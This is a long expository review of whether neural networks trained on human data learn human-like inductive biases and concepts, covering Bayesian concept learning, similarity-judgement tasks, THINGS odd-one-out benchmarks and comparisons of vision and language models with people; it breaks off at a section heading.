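# Whether AI systems trained on human data learn human-like biases and concepts, and how to test it

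## What inductive biases and concepts are, and what a match would mean

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. Every learner needs inductive biases, because data alone never determine what to expect in the next case. A young child who hears a new word for an unfamiliar wooden object will usually apply the word to other things of that shape rather than to other things made of wood, although the example fits both meanings. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, also have inductive biases. Developers train them largely on people's photographs and writing, which raises the question of whether they learn to generalise as people do.

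Much of the research on this question concerns concepts. A concept is what a person or a model uses to group things, judge how alike they are and infer properties not yet seen. For example, someone with the concept *dog* can pick out dogs in a park and expects a new one to bark. Researchers often call it "human alignment" when a model's groupings or choices agree with people's. The phrase here does not mean agreement with human values, though the two subjects overlap in one respect, discussed below.

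### Why data never fix a generalisation

A toy case shows the problem. In the lecture slides *Bayesian concept learning cont'd*, Murphy considers the sixteen rules that take two yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no. One observation eliminates eight of them. For each combination of inputs not yet seen, half of the remaining rules return yes and half return no. This even split persists however many combinations the learner has seen, so a learner with no preference among rules cannot predict the output for any unseen combination.

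The standard illustration is the number game, which Tenenbaum used in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* to study how people learn a concept from a few examples. The player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 that fit a hidden rule, and judges which other numbers would fit it. Given 2, 8, 16 and 64, nearly everyone thinks of powers of two, although "even numbers" and "powers of two except 32" also fit.

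Tenenbaum's account uses Bayes' rule. Each candidate rule *h* has a prior, a probability before any examples arrive, and a likelihood, the probability of drawing these particular examples if *h* were the true rule. If the examples are random draws from the numbers that *h* accepts, and *h* accepts |*h*| numbers, then *n* examples have likelihood (1/|*h*|)^*n*, so

probability of *h* after the examples ∝ prior of *h* × (1/|*h*|)^*n*

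for every rule that accepts all the examples, and zero for the rest. Small rules therefore gain on large ones with each example, an effect that Tenenbaum calls the size principle.

| Rule | Numbers accepted | Likelihood of 2, 8, 16, 64 | Relative to "powers of two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers up to 100 | 50 | 0.00000016 | 1/4,800 |
| Powers of two from 2 to 64 | 6 | 0.00077 | 1 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 0.0016 | 2.1 |
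| 2, 8, 16 and 64 only | 4 | 0.0039 | 5.1 |

Four examples that are all powers of two favour the rule "powers of two" over "even numbers" by (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to one. *Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2006) calls such a run a suspicious coincidence if the rule were "even". A player who first thought "even numbers" a thousand times more plausible would still favour "powers of two" by nearly five to one after seeing the examples.

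In the bottom half of the table, "powers of two except 32" fits the examples better than "powers of two", by a factor of (6/5)^4, because it spreads its probability over five numbers instead of six. A bare list of the examples fits best of all. Choosing hypotheses by fit alone therefore leads to memorisation, and only a prior prevents it. If a player starts out considering "powers of two" a hundred times more plausible than the version with the exception, the odds after four examples are still about 48 to one. Evidence can overturn a prior this strong, but it would take twenty-six draws without a 32 to reverse the odds.

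Most of the inductive bias in Tenenbaum's model comes from choosing which rules to consider, before any probabilities are assigned. A hundred numbers have 2^100 subsets, each a possible rule. The model considers 5,083 of them: mathematical properties such as "odd" or "multiple of ten", and intervals such as "between 16 and 23". All other subsets in effect have a prior of zero. The model then predicts whether a new number belongs by averaging over the remaining rules, weighted by their probabilities.

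Eight people played the game in his experiment. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most numbers middling ratings, rating 8 slightly higher than 9 and 17 higher than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, their ratings were nearly all-or-none. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted nearby numbers but lost confidence two or three steps beyond the examples. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 74% for a version without the size principle and 47% for one that picked the single best-fitting rule. The sample is small, but the pattern is orderly and shows the same learner generalizing by resemblance or by rule, depending on the examples.

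People have different priors. Murphy remarks that a child and a mathematics professor would reach different answers from the same numbers. Do, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *From Priors to Predictions*, studied people solving puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden transformation. In one puzzle, the correct rule turned every connected region of fewer than three tiles green. Some participants recoloured the blue and grey regions whatever their size, and others recoloured only the blue ones. Do and colleagues attribute such errors to a wrong starting assumption, in this case that only colour mattered. Many people gave the same few wrong answers, which random slips would not produce. A claim that an AI system generalises as people do therefore depends on which people are meant and how far they agree with one another.

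### Where a network's biases come from, and how to score agreement

A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. For each input, such as a picture or some text, a layer produces a list of numbers called a vector. This vector is the network's representation of the input. Researchers commonly treat two inputs as alike for the network when their vectors are close together.

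Such a system gets its biases from its architecture and its training, not from a table of priors that someone wrote into it. Designers build in some bias through the architecture. A convolutional network, for example, recognises a pattern wherever it falls in an image. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text, and a vision model learns from a large stock of images, often with labels or captions. Most language models that the public uses then go through instruction tuning, in which developers train the model further on requests paired with good replies, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing the text. Both stages can put human judgements into the model.

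In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave o1-mini, an older OpenAI model, 255 sets of examples from the number game. They fitted a version of Tenenbaum's equation to its answers and to people's. The fit placed 90% of people's prior on mathematical rules and 10% on intervals, while it placed all of o1-mini's prior on rules. After a single example, o1-mini mostly accepted only that number, whereas people already spread their guesses over other numbers. The comparison is rough because the equation described o1-mini's answers much less well than people's.

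Newer models still show the preference for rules in at least some cases. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 258 psychology experiments converted so that both people and models can take them, includes a game with the examples 15, 39 and 35. Asked whether 41 was likely to come next, 18% of people said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in every run, explaining that all the numbers were odd. Yet the size principle favours the interval from 15 to 39, which holds 25 numbers, over the 50 odd numbers in the game. The three examples are eight times as likely under the interval. Only a strong prior for rules, or a habit of settling on one rule and ignoring the rest, would produce such uniform answers. Wu and colleagues picked this item because the disagreement was large, and only eleven people answered it, so it illustrates a difference but doesn't measure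 how common it is.

The noise ceiling is the best score any model could get, given how much people disagree with one another. To estimate it, Wu and colleagues randomly split each experiment's participants into two halves, correlated the halves' average answers, corrected for the smaller samples, and squared the result. For text experiments the ceiling was 0.93, while the best model's average answers scored 0.59 on the same scale. For images the figures were 0.95 and 0.58, and for video 0.92 and 0.43. The gap was smaller, but still present, when 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments. Their averages matched the original ones at 0.84, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's matched them at 0.62.

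### Four things "the same concept" can mean

A person and a model that both use the word "dog" can match in several ways. They may give the same verdicts on familiar items, calling spaniels and terriers dogs but not cats. They may share a similarity structure, so that both place a husky nearer to a wolf than to a poodle. One common test of this asks which of three items is the odd one out. They may agree on the word's extension, the whole set of things it covers, including cases neither has encountered, such as a wolf-dog cross or a robot with fur. Or the word may play the same role in inference, so that both conclude from "it is a dog" that the thing was born and needs food. A test usually measures only one of these kinds of match, and readers can easily mistake its result for evidence of another.

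Agreement on the whole extension guarantees agreement on familiar items, but two concepts can agree on familiar items and differ on others. "Powers of two" and "powers of two except 32" agree on 99 numbers out of a hundred. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites an image classifier that had in effect learned to apply "wolf" to snow, because the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. Its answers would have looked correct on more photographs of the same kind.

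School exams face the same difficulty but still work. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the conceivable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a well-chosen question exposes the mistake. The paper calls a set of questions a keystone if any person who answers all of them correctly must have the concept right in every case. This inference relies on the limited ways people misunderstand, so if a model can misunderstand in ways that no person does, it can pass the keystone questions and still have the concept wrong.

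A person who can define a concept correctly can usually use it too. One study tested whether this holds for AI models. Seven models, all since superseded, correctly defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they misjudged roughly 28% of examples, compared with 50% for guessing, and failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that did not rhyme. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) points to a similar gap in a different skill, solving ARC-style puzzles. It posed ten test questions for each puzzle, and Qwen3.5-27B got at least one right on 93.21% of the puzzles and all ten on 23.17%. Some of those failures may come from misapplying a correctly inferred rule, which the count does not separate from inferring the wrong rule.

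Counting correct answers can also miss differences in which correct answers people and models prefer. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) used 100 easy puzzles with three to eight correct answers each. It scored how evenly the correct answers from people and from three recent models were spread over the possibilities, from 0 (always the same one) to 1 (all equally often). People averaged 0.82 and the models between 0.29 and 0.48, and the models' choices resembled one another's more than they resembled people's. Part of the human spread must come from pooling many different people, whereas each model is one system run a hundred times.

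Similarity structure and extension can vary independently. Two speakers can rank animals identically by how similar they are to a typical dog, yet disagree about where in that ranking "dog" stops applying. Two players can also agree on which numbers are even while one thinks of 10 as close to 11 and the other thinks of it as close to 100. Rane and colleagues therefore treat matching geometry between representations as a clue, and warn that it does not guarantee human-like use of a concept.

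Two concepts can apply to the same things on every observed occasion and still support different inferences. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit sits in the grass. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing cannot settle which, because wherever there is one there is the other. But the two meanings give different answers to the question of how many gavagai are in the field. In people, the abilities to apply a concept, explain it, spot errors in its use and reason about what would follow if things were different tend to go together, though imperfectly. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that separate circuits may support each of these abilities in language models, so good performance on one is weaker evidence for the rest than it would be in people. In its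 example, Anthropic's language model Claude described a sound method for a calculation, but analysis of the network's internal workings showed that it had reached the answer by a different method.

For anyone giving instructions, a concept's extension, the set of cases it covers, matters most. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces part of the written guidance for Claude under the heading "Avoiding harm". The factors it lists include how probable the harm is, how many people it affects, whether they consented and whether Claude is its proximate cause. Two readers could accept all of this, reason from it in the same way, and still disagree on whether embarrassment is a harm or what counts as consent. The guidance does what its writers intended only if they and the reader apply its words to the same cases, and the cases that matter most are often ones the writers never considered. *Concept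 Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) makes this argument formally for a system that infers people's values from their behavior. If the system is wrong about the concepts behind a person's choices, it will be systematically wrong about the person's values too.

### Biases a learner brings and regularities it copies

A model can give human-like answers because its training text contains them. That text includes worked puzzles, comments about which things are similar, and the published results of psychology experiments. A network that reproduces this material has learned a regularity in its data, but that gives little reason to expect human-like behaviour where no human record exists.

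Behaviour often doesn't show why people and models share a bias. For example, people tend to judge an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that language models show the same tendency. The models may have picked it up from the reasoning in their training text. Or any system that learns to predict the world may come to rely on what is plausible, in which case people and models developed the bias separately.

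Training a model on human data does not ensure that it behaves like a person. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in the text people write, and training to predict that text made the model favor it. People counting by hand have no comparable trouble with 29.

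The distinction also depends on which data is meant. Most people get their preference for "powers of two" over "powers of two except 32" partly from school, but once they have it, it works as a prior whenever they meet four new numbers. Similarly, whatever a language model learns from its pretraining text becomes its inductive bias towards the examples in a prompt. Some methods recover a model's priors from its answers. In iterated learning, for example, each answer supplies the data for the next question. Such methods can therefore show what the bias is but not where it came from. To find its origin, an experimenter has to hold the learner fixed and change its training data, or train different learners on the same data.

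Neither is possible from outside with a finished commercial model, so researchers use indirect checks. Wu and colleagues showed models the materials of 175 published experiments, with names removed, and asked for the title of the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of them. How close its guesses were to the true titles was not significantly related to how well its answers matched people's (a correlation of 0.11), so simple recall of the published results is an unlikely explanation for the agreement. The check would not detect a subtler influence from the many ordinary sentences in which people show how they sort and compare things.

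## Similarity judgements and vision models

A simple way to compare a person's concepts with a network's is to find out which things each treats as similar. Psychologists worked out how to do this with people decades before networks were capable enough to compare with them. They also found that people's similarity judgements do not behave quite like distances, which matters because most tests of vision models treat similarity as closeness between vectors.

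### Mental maps and where they fail

In 1962 the psychologist Roger Shepard published a method for turning similarity ratings into a map, which psychologists call multidimensional scaling. It relies on the order of the ratings, from the most similar pair to the least. A computer moves points around until the more similar items lie closer together, in as few dimensions as will fit the ratings. When Shepard applied the method to ratings of fourteen colours, the points formed a rough circle from red through yellow, green and blue to violet and back towards red. Red and violet light lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, so the circle reflects how people see colour rather than the wavelengths of the light.

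Shepard argued in 1987 that such maps also predict generalisation. In experiments, the chance that people and animals would transfer a learned response from one item to another fell roughly exponentially with the distance between the items on the map. If a network's map matched people's, and the network also generalised by distance, it would extend a new fact to the same things that people do. Similarity judgements are therefore indirect evidence about inductive bias. Researchers can collect them without access to a system's internals. Ku and colleagues include them among psychology's tools for studying language models.

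In 1977, Amos Tversky disputed the idea that people judge similarity by distance on a mental map. Distance is the same in both directions, but his participants rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. A detour through a third point is also never shorter than the direct route, yet Jamaica resembles Cuba in geography and Cuba resembled Russia in politics, and hardly anyone would call Jamaica similar to Russia. Judgements also depended on the other options. When Tversky asked which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most like Austria, people most often chose Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, most chose Hungary. Poland had paired naturally with Hungary because both were communist, whereas Norway paired naturally with Sweden.

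Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features:

similarity of *a* to *b* = θ·f(features of both) − α·f(features of *a* only) − β·f(features of *b* only)

Here f measures how much a set of features stands out, and θ, α and β are weights. If people attend mainly to the first item, α is larger than β. Tversky's participants knew more about China than about North Korea, so China's unshared features lowered the similarity rating more when China came first. As a result, they rated "China is like North Korea" lower than "North Korea is like China".

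Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that spatial models can still fit human judgements very well if the context may stretch some dimensions and shrink others. Most tests of vision models leave out this adjustment and measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, or a similar product. This measure is the same in both directions and does not change with the other items shown, so a model scored this way cannot reproduce the China asymmetry or the Austria reversal, however human-like it is in other respects.

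### Collecting judgements and comparing them

The most direct way to measure similarity judgements is to ask people to rate each pair of items, say from 1 to 10. But people may use the scale differently, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of items. Dragging pictures around a screen until the distances between them show how alike they are is faster, because one layout covers many pairs. However, a single layout has only two dimensions to show all the ways the pictures differ.

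In the triplet odd-one-out task, participants see three pictures and choose the one least like the other two. As Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, participants don't have to interpret a scale or know how strong a resemblance is. But each answer carries little information, so researchers need many of them. *Aligned Machine* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both pictures and text, uses a related task in which people judge which of two pairs is more alike.

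Researchers often compare a model with people's similarity ratings or arrangements using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008. RSA uses two similarity matrices, one from people and one from the model, that record how alike each pair of items is. For example, a set of 118 photographs gives 6,903 pairs. The analyst correlates the two matrices' values across all pairs, often by rank so that only their order matters. Because RSA compares only the matrices, the two systems need not have the same number of units or any corresponding parts.

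People might judge a lizard and a dog to be the most alike, followed by the lizard and a leaf, and finally the dog and the leaf. A model might swap the first two pairs because the lizard and the leaf are both green. The Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings would be 0.5. In the odd-one-out task, the same swap would count as a complete miss, because people would pick the leaf and the model would pick the dog.

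### The odd-one-out rule and THINGS

The simplest way to get an odd-one-out choice from a model is to find the most similar pair and take the item left over. People are less consistent than that, so researchers who fit models to human choices use a rule with probabilities. For items *i*, *j* and *k*,

P(*k* is the odd one out) = exp(S_ij/τ) / [exp(S_ij/τ) + exp(S_ik/τ) + exp(S_jk/τ)]

where S_ij is the similarity of *i* and *j*, and the temperature τ sets how decisive the choices are. Suppose dog and cat have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0.5 with car. At a temperature of 1, exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(0.5) is 1.65, so the probability of choosing car is 7.39/(7.39 + 1.65 + 1.65), or about 0.69. Dog and cat get about 0.15 each. Halving the temperature raises car to 0.91, while a very high temperature brings all three towards one-third.

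Someone who chose by this rule would pick "car" 69% of the time. Even a model that knew the rule exactly could do no better than always answer "car", which would be right 69% of the time. Randomness in human choices limits every model's score in the same way, and this limit is called the noise ceiling.

The main source of such choices is THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 kinds of everyday object. The full collection, used in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), has 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people, with one photograph per object. The objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so the answers cover less than half of one per cent of them, but each pair of objects has appeared about eight times on average, with varying third objects. To fill the gaps, researchers describe each object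 with a short list of numbers that predicts the choices. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) uses a published description with 66 numbers per object as its point of comparison.

To estimate the highest attainable score, the group that produced the original data collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. The best possible guess matches an individual's answer about 67% of the time, compared with one-third for random guessing. A model that scores 50% is therefore about halfway between random guessing and the highest attainable score. The triplets are drawn at random from so many objects that most contain three unrelated things, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, so the task mainly tests broad distinctions. Each object has only one photograph, so a good score shows agreement with people about those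 photographs, which may not extend to other examples of the same kind of object.

### What made a difference in the early comparisons

The 2022 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues is the historical baseline for vision models. It used an earlier release of THINGS, which had 1.46 million odd-one-out choices from 5,301 people, and two smaller datasets from arrangement tasks. It ran the photographs through many existing networks and compared each network's odd-one-out choices with people's.

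A network's accuracy at classifying photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, correlated only 0.10 with its accuracy on the human triplets. The researchers also compared networks that differed in one respect at a time. Networks with different architectures but the same training objective matched people about equally well, even when their ImageNet accuracy differed widely. Changing the objective while keeping the architecture fixed changed the match substantially. The number of adjustable parameters in a network was unrelated to how well it matched people.

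Some networks learn without labels by producing similar vectors for two altered copies of the same photograph. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 also learn to produce dissimilar vectors for different photographs. They matched people's similarity judgements better than three networks trained without this second objective, but those three performed better on ImageNet.

Training data also mattered. Networks trained on captioned pictures, or on a very large and varied labelled collection, generally matched human judgements better than those trained on ImageNet, although this became consistent only after the adjustment described next. The quantity of data probably doesn't explain this, because the caption-trained networks scored similarly even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Networks trained on EcoSet, a collection designed partly to suit human perception, matched human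 judgements less well than ImageNet networks did.

The study mostly used already trained networks that differed in many ways at once, so its controlled comparisons are stronger evidence than its overall rankings. The arrangement data showed the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be a product of the odd-one-out task. A later survey of 162 vision models, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), found that models sharing more structure with other models tended to match people better.

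### What linear probing adds

A network may score low because it lacks the information that people use, or because it has the information but gives it the wrong weight. If colour dominates a network's vectors and the difference between animals and plants takes up only a small part of them, the network will put the lizard with the leaf even though it could tell an animal from a plant.

Linear probing helps to separate the two. The researcher multiplies every vector by the same matrix, which can stretch some directions, shrink others and rotate the whole space. The researcher fits the matrix to make the human choices as probable as possible under the choice rule, with a penalty on large entries to discourage memorisation, and then scores the transformed vectors on triplets of objects left out of the fitting.

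In the 2022 study, probing raised the scores of the networks trained on captions or on the largest labelled collection to between 60% and 61.5%. A description fitted directly to people's choices, with no network involved, reached 64%. The matrices also improved the match with the two arrangement datasets, which had not been used in the fitting, so they had captured something more general than one set of answers. Architecture and size still made no visible difference. After probing, the networks still represented food and animals well, but sports equipment and things associated with royalty poorly.

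Some networks gain much more than others. In the preprint of the 2025 article (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), a closely related linear adjustment raised the THINGS score of SigLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, from 43% to 62%. ViT-L, a large network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, went from 35% to only 44%. SigLIP's vectors already contained much of the information people rely on, but with the wrong weights. The same procedure recovered little of that information from ViT-L.

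A probed score describes what can be extracted from a network with the help of human answers, not how the network groups things without them. For vectors of 768 numbers, a common size, the matrix has about 590,000 entries, all fitted to people's choices. Testing on new objects guards against simple memorisation, but the human data still contribute to the result. Researchers have used simulations (discussed later) to check whether probing identifies the right model.

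### Broad distinctions and category boundaries

A single THINGS score does not show which kinds of distinction a model gets wrong. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) introduced a dataset called Levels, which sorts triplets into three kinds. Broad triplets contain things from quite different categories, while fine triplets contain things from within one category. Boundary triplets typically contain two pictures from one category and one from another, to test whether a model can tell where one category ends and the other begins. A model's score is the share of triplets on which it picks the same picture as the majority of participants.

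| Model, unmodified | Main training | Broad | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| ViT-L | Labels | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| CapPa | Writing captions | 43.0% | 49.4% | 70.4% |
| SigLIP | Matching captions | 46.9% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
| DINOv1 | No labels | 52.4% | 62.9% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 | No labels | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pictures and text | 55.0% | 58.8% | 89.2% |
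| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pictures and text | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
| *Agreement among people* | | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

The published article confirms the human figures and most of the extremes among the vision models. Its range on broad triplets is 36% to 57%, slightly narrower than in the preprint's full table, where ViT-L scores a little lower. The remaining entries come from that table. The article's main text says only that the two Gemini models, which answer in words, did as well as the better vision models or slightly better. Their exact scores come from the preprint.

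ViT-L shows the pattern most clearly, with the best score of any unmodified model at category boundaries and the worst on broad distinctions, where it was barely above guessing. Training on labels explains much of this. A network trained to label photographs benefits from separating lizards from leaves, but the task does not require it to place lizards nearer to dogs than to leaves. In ViT-B, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits because of shared texture, colour or background. Size did not help here either, as the smallest of the three label-trained networks scored 40% on broad triplets, higher than both larger ones.

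The linear adjustment fitted to THINGS shows that the fault differs between networks. According to the preprint, the adjustment raised SigLIP's score on broad triplets from 47% to 68%, while ViT-L reached only 42%. On fine triplets it sometimes lowered scores, as with DINOv1, which fell from 63% to 61%.

A model can score above the agreement among people, as SigLIP does with 68%, because two people drawn at random agree with each other less often than either agrees with the majority. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), which introduces a measure of image similarity, calculates how often two random people agree by squaring the share of votes for each option and adding the results. If 70% of people choose one picture, 20% another and 10% the third, two random people agree 54% of the time, but a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time.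 Gemini 2.5 Pro's 61% on broad triplets is therefore similar to the agreement between people, but a higher score is possible. Versions of the vision models that the researchers had fine-tuned on human-like judgements scored between 66% and 69%.

Broad triplets are also hard for people, who took a median of 3.3 seconds to judge them, compared with 2.0 seconds for boundary triplets. The researchers measured each model's uncertainty by how evenly the choice rule spread probability over the three pictures. For the unmodified models, this uncertainty was almost unrelated to people's response times on broad triplets (correlations of −0.01 to 0.18) and more closely related on boundary triplets (0.21 to 0.43).

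### Newer models on the same task

Google has since replaced both Gemini models. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 500 THINGS triplets. They compared each answer with the most common human answer rather than an individual's, so the ceiling is higher, at 86%, which is how often the most common answer stays the same when researchers repeat the test.

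Fifteen of the models were encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector. The best encoder, CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, scored 49.8%. Ten of the 23 commercial models, which are available only through their makers' services, beat CLIP. All 23 belong to the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 generations or later. With 500 triplets, each score is uncertain by up to about four points either way, so the results support a general advantage for the commercial group more firmly than any ranking within it. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest of the group, also beat CLIP, so size was not the deciding factor.

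Seven smaller models with openly available weights did no better than a model that ignored the pictures. The first picture was the most common human answer in 39% of the triplets, so always answering "1" scores 39%. Several of the small models answered "1" almost every time. Some of them contain the kind of encoder that did better when tested alone. The encoder's information about similarity was not reflected in their answers, and a test of their vectors would have given a more favourable result. Tests of vectors and tests of answers can therefore give different results for the same model.

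A model's agreement with people on one kind of similarity is weak evidence that it will agree with them on another. The same study also used 120 triplets of coloured marks from charts, with human data on how different the colours look. DINOv2 was the best encoder at 70%, while CLIP scored 51%. On THINGS objects, CLIP had scored higher, with 50% to DINOv2's 43%. Training on captions seems to favour similarity in category, while training on images alone seems to favour similarity in appearance. This fits the 2022 finding that the training objective matters more than the architecture.

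Comparing scores across studies is risky. The base-size version of DINOv2 scored 43% here but 51% on THINGS in the Levels preprint. The two tests differed in their choice of triplets and their scoring.

### Judgements that change with the context

The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected in 1972 that similarity means little until someone says in what respect, because any two things are alike in some way. In practice, the surrounding items often suggest which respect to compare, as Poland and Norway did in the Austria example. In the odd-one-out task, the third picture can do this. A dog and a horse go together as animals when the third picture is a car, but when it is a cat, the horse may be the odd one out because the dog and cat are both pets. Averaging over many third items gives one general similarity score for each pair, which hides these shifts.

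The context in which people judge similarity affects what a network learns from them. Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026), in *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, collected similarity judgements of medical pathology images and of household items. They varied the context of the rating task to shift the judgements, and trained vision models on those judgements. The models' performance differed widely between contexts. The researchers concluded that performance alone may be a poor measure of whether a model's representations match people's.

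A network's vectors usually stay fixed whatever else is in view, and the Levels researchers list this among the limitations of their own models. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, let the context alter the comparison. They score the likeness of pictures *i* and *j*, given a context picture *c*, as

S_ij given *c* = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

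where x_i and x_j are the pictures' adjusted vectors and A_c is a matrix computed from the context picture. If A_c left every direction unchanged, the result would be the ordinary cosine. Otherwise it stretches some directions and shrinks others, much as Nosofsky had proposed for people, although the human version seems to work on a few set dimensions and A_c can act on any direction.

One example uses pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context grouped the two vehicles and picked the dog as the odd one out. With a deer as context, people chose the canoe as the odd one out, and so did the context-sensitive model. The table gives the share of human choices that each of three networks predicted correctly on held-out data.

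| Network | Unmodified | Linear adjustment only | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |

Context added seven to ten percentage points beyond the linear adjustment, and the gain was about the same in versions of the networks that other researchers had already fine-tuned on human-like judgements.

These gains are weaker evidence about context than they appear, because participants did not choose an odd one out. They saw a central picture, the context, surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues made triplets from the two chosen pictures and one of the six rejected ones, and counted the rejected picture as the odd one out. This assumes that the two chosen pictures are more like each other than like the rejected one, which participants were never asked to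 judge. A model can also score well by rejecting whichever picture least resembles the central one. The formula allows this because, if A_c keeps only the central picture's direction, a pair's score is the product of the two pictures' similarities to the central picture. The model without context never receives the central picture, so it cannot use this shortcut. Some of the gain may therefore come from receiving a fourth relevant picture, and not from any human-like change in how the other three compare.

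Researchers can also specify in words which aspect of the images to compare. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, people choose the odd one out based on a named aspect, and the model receives the same aspect as a text prompt. When the model compared the frames of a video with its opening frame, camera angle and sunlight dominated the overall similarity, but a prompt could shift the comparison to the position of a cup's handle.

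## Similarity judgements and language models

Researchers can measure how similarly a language model treats two words in two ways. They can ask the model in a prompt how similar the words are, as they would ask a person, or they can feed it the words, record its internal activations and calculate how close the two vectors are. Most commercial models allow only prompting, because their makers keep the activations private. As with the vision models, the two methods can give different results, and some apparent conflicts between studies arise because the researchers used different methods.

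### Prompted answers and activations

In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) used both methods on public language models with 270 million to 9 billion parameters. They examined the activations of 32 models and prompted the 15 that were instruction-tuned. Each question asked which of two options was closer in meaning to an anchor word. Across 2,539 questions, they counted how often a model agreed with the majority choice of at least 17 people. Guessing would score 50%, and the average participant agreed with the majority 82% of the time.

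They read a choice from the activations by taking the option whose vector had the higher cosine similarity to the anchor's. They repeated this at every layer, and the table gives the score at each model's best layer.

| Model | Activations, pretraining only | Activations, instruction-tuned | Prompted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 66% | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66% | 79% | 79% |
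| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 78% | 80% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 81% | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 77% | 79% | 70% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 77% | 82% | 83% |

The activations of the smallest Qwen model matched people almost as well as the average participant did, but its answers were no better than guessing. Badly formatted replies explain little of this gap, since they made up only 4% of the total. In the largest model of each family in the table, the answers scored within about a point of the activations. But even if a model's activations and answers each agree with the majority on 82% of questions, they could differ from each other on as many as 36%.

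The methods can disagree because they make different demands. A word's activation vector holds whatever may help the model predict the text that follows, probably including spelling, grammar and how common the word is. Cosine similarity counts all of this, whether or not it bears on meaning. A prompt specifies what to compare, but a good answer depends on following the instruction, keeping track of the options and replying in a usable form. The OpenELM model with 450 million parameters had the best activation score of any pretrained model, at 82%, but its instruction-tuned version almost never gave a valid answer when prompted. Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular test. Ku and colleagues apply this distinction to language models and warn that a failure may reflect the phrasing of the question.

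The question can also be ambiguous. With *cat* as the anchor and *rat* and *meow* as the options, most people chose *meow*, while the activations of every pretrained model favoured *rat*. A rat is an animal like a cat, and a meow is the sound a cat makes. Neither answer is wrong, because the task did not specify which kind of closeness to judge. The activations were also poor at predicting which questions would divide people. The correlation between how clearly a model favoured one option and how much the participants agreed was below 0.4.

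Prompting sometimes matches people's judgements more closely than vectors do. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, tried both methods on 48 objects and correlated the resulting similarity matrices with people's. For Qwen2-VL, which takes images and text, the correlation was 0.70 for prompted choices and 0.42 for vectors. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. Neither comparison is quite even. The Qwen vectors came from the model's image encoder, so they left out whatever its language component adds. The Llama vectors came from the last layer, although Linhardt and colleagues found that the best layer varies between models.

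### Object dimensions from 4.7 million choices

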